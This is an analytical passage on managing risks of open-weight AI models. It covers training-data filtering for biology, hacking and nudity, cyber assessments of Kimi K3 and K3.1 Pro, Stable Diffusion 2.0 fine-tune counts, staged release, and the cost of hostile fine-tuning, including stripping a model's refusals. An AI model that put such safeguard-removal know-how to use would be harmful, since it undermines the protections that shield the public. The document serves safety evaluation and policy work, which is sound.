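OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this result. But the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so they underestimated those models and made the comparison harder for gpt-oss. The larger problem is that OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly by whether it would add much to what people could already download. If every developer may exceed the best existing open model by three points, ten successive releases can raise the level by 30 points while each passes the test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend considering a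 model's absolute risk too.

The study also tested a weak form of filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, but not before training o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. The two did about equally well on biology. This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, which removed nearly all the text on its topic. After a cut like OpenAI's, a fact that appeared 100 times in the data would still appear about 50 times.

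### Stronger open models since then

The best open models have since become much better at hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two government institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, reached step 11, and the leading American closed models averaged 28.5.

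Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so an attacker would not have needed to remove them. However, in a separate test with 41 flaws in Chrome, it never took full control of its target, while the best closed models did so with about 20 of the flaws. By September, Anthropic was reporting that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits for Chrome.

The joint assessment did not cover biology, so open models' abilities there can only be estimated roughly, from how far they lag behind closed models in general. O'Brien and colleagues put that lag at six to twelve months. OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as "High" for biology in July 2025, as a precaution. If the same lag holds for biology, an open model would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026. But an open model whose training data was thoroughly filtered for biology could match the best closed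 models at programming and remain well behind them on pathogens.

### Moonshot's cut

Moonshot tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3 introduced in October 2026. Maier (2026) summarises the company's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

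Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two. Each version had three attempts to write a working exploit for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
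| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The extra training would have added 57 points, and the cuts prevented 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can make up much of the difference by making more attempts. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the released model would need between four and five attempts to match the unfiltered version's results in three. Some tasks may have become impossible for the released model, and more attempts would not help with those.

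The result provides little evidence about the kind of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about security. Programming is also a poor candidate for filtering, because repairing software and attacking it take many of the same skills.

K3's weakness at hacking may have been an unintended result of its training data. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that Moonshot could have trained K3 largely on the output of Anthropic's Claude models, which block advanced hacking requests. If so, K3's training data was in effect filtered, and the weakness lasted only until Moonshot trained K3's successor more heavily.

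Even with the cuts, K3.1 Pro came close to Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of programming agents, scoring 65.7% against 66.4%. Without a score for the uncut version, nobody can tell whether the cuts lowered its score. They did make the model less useful to people who look for flaws in order to fix them. Moonshot itself argues that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review.

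K3.1 Pro's size protects it from most hobbyists more effectively than the cuts do. It is based on K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. That is almost nine times as many as GLM-5.3, which is already too large for most home computers.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the versions people kept

Image and video generators have a longer record of how users respond to filtering by developers. The generator released in August 2022 was trained on web images that included a good deal of pornography and some CSAM. It came with a separate filter to block nude images, which anyone who downloaded the model could turn off.

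In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it had trained after filtering out adult images. Users complained that the new version was useless for nudity. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual images and found more than 179,000 made with the first generation of Stable Diffusion and 128 made with the second. They call this an empirical success for filtering.

The paper's counts of fine-tunes suggest a more modest conclusion. The paper also reports the ratio of sexual to ordinary fine-tunes for each generation (0.49 and 0.20), which lets readers calculate the number of ordinary ones.

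| Fine-tunes on Civitai | First generation | Stable Diffusion 2.x | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 199 |
| Ordinary (calculated) | about 75,700 | about 930 | 81 |

People avoided the second generation for almost everything. After adjusting for this, the first generation attracted about 2.5 times as many sexual fine-tunes as one would expect, not 199 times. Filtering caused some of the second generation's unpopularity, because the strict filter had removed many ordinary pictures of people. About two weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1 with a looser filter.

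The older generator remained free to download, and people who wanted pornography kept using it. The 186 sexual fine-tunes show that retraining the filtered version was possible, but few people had a reason to do it. The episode is good evidence that filtering makes a particular model less useful for fake nudes, but weak evidence that it reduces their number, at least while an unfiltered model of similar quality is available.

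A filtered model would deter more people if it were good enough to make them abandon older models. Video generators are improving quickly enough for that to happen, but a few unfiltered or badly filtered models already dominate. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten popular families of open video models and found that one accounted for 94% of the sexual videos they counted on Civitai. It also accounted for 91% of the ordinary videos, so most of its lead there comes from general popularity. The Reddit figures are better evidence that people favor it for sexual content, since the same family had 40% of search results in sexual forums and 16% in ordinary ones. Its developer says it filtered all its training data for sexual content but gives no details, and the filter evidently achieved little.

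Kamachee and colleagues argue that one developer's precautions are still useful when another's unsafe model is available. Many offenders are teenagers, who may give up at a small obstacle. They cite research on piracy in which removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison is fair for a hub that hides undressing tools, but less so for filtering, which leaves the old models as easy to find as before.

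Filtering nudity also does not stop someone from training a generator on a neighbour's face. That person would need a second adapter to restore the nudity, and Civitai hosts thousands that improve video models' sexual output. Having to find and combine two files might deter a teenager, but it would not deter a practised hobbyist.

A more promising approach would make an image generator resist one kind of retraining and accept others. Most attempts to remove an ability after training are easy to reverse, but Kamachee and colleagues describe an experimental method that withstood 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images and still let the model learn from harmless ones. If that worked outside the laboratory, people could still make adapters for their own faces or a watercolour style.

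### Staged release and tests against hostile fine-tuning

A developer can also release a model in stages. It might first let people send requests to the model on its own servers, then let them fine-tune it there, and publish the weights last. During the second stage, the developer could see what people try to teach the model, which is the best available preview of what hobbyists will do on their own computers. If it finds worrying uses, it can still add safeguards or keep the weights private.

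Recent releases have left little time for this. Moonshot offered K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The British and American institutes published their assessment on July 23, four days before the deadline. The planned interval for K3.1 Pro was 12 days. Two weeks may be enough to run a set of hacking tests, but hardly enough to retrain a model in response to the results.

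Testing a model as released isn't sufficient either, as gpt-oss's refusal to answer the biology test shows. The tester has to decide how much effort to assume from an attacker, and that effort varies hugely across the examples so far.

| Modification | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|
| Adapter of one person | 24 cents |
| Biology retraining in *Deep Ignorance* | $136, plus the data |
| Removing the refusals of GLM-5.3 | $1,200 |
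| OpenAI's imagined attacker | At least $1 million |

Testers should assume the largest effort that someone might put into modifying a model before giving it away, rather than the effort of a typical hobbyist, because typical hobbyists download what more capable people upload. For an image generator, that might be a few thousand dollars, since enthusiasts spend that much on their own equipment. For a model near the "High" level in biology, testers should assume an attacker with far more money, because a single secret user could do enormous harm.

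Few developers do any of this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it under hostile fine-tuning before release. Four of the developers of the ten video model families mention filtering their training data, each in less than a paragraph. None mentions staged release or tests under fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten and received one brief reply. They read only English-language reports, so they may have missed information published in other languages.

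Cost explains some of this. A university group can't spend $1 million attacking its own model, and long staged releases are also harder for small developers. A public institute could run the tests for them, as the British and American institutes did for K3, and reserve the most expensive tests for models strong enough to need them.

### Who can make a developer do it

The EU's ban on undressing tools and Arkansas's law on image generators both give developers a reason to filter, because under both it matters whether a developer had reasonable safeguards. But the EU's ban may not cover a company that publishes only weights. Liability to victims could give developers another reason to filter.

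Customers have limited influence. People who download a model for free have no payment to withhold, and those who pay to use it on the developer's servers mostly want it to be more capable. A security firm, for example, would rather have the 9.5 points that Moonshot removed. Governments and large companies could make hostile fine-tuning tests a condition of buying a developer's paid services, even if the developer is foreign, though they would probably ask about hacking and biological weapons before fake nudes.

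That leaves voluntary standards. Moonshot says it made its cuts so that an open release would not extend what freely available models can do. It may also have wanted to look responsible, because in July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. It published a comparison with and without filtering, which other developers could easily copy.

Moonshot defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro is less capable at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. This principle is weaker than it sounds because the limit rises whenever a closed model improves, so it could eventually permit an open model of any strength. It also doesn't restrain competitors, and DeepSeek's open model is better at hacking than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test.

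Foreign laws that apply to Chinese developers are hard to enforce. A Chinese company may have few assets in Europe from which the EU could collect a fine, and an Arkansas judgment would be even harder to collect in Beijing. American chip controls put pressure on Chinese companies by limiting their computing power, but they don't regulate what goes into the training data. The Chinese government could require companies to filter training data or test models against hostile fine-tuning before publishing the weights, and it has the power to enforce such a rule.
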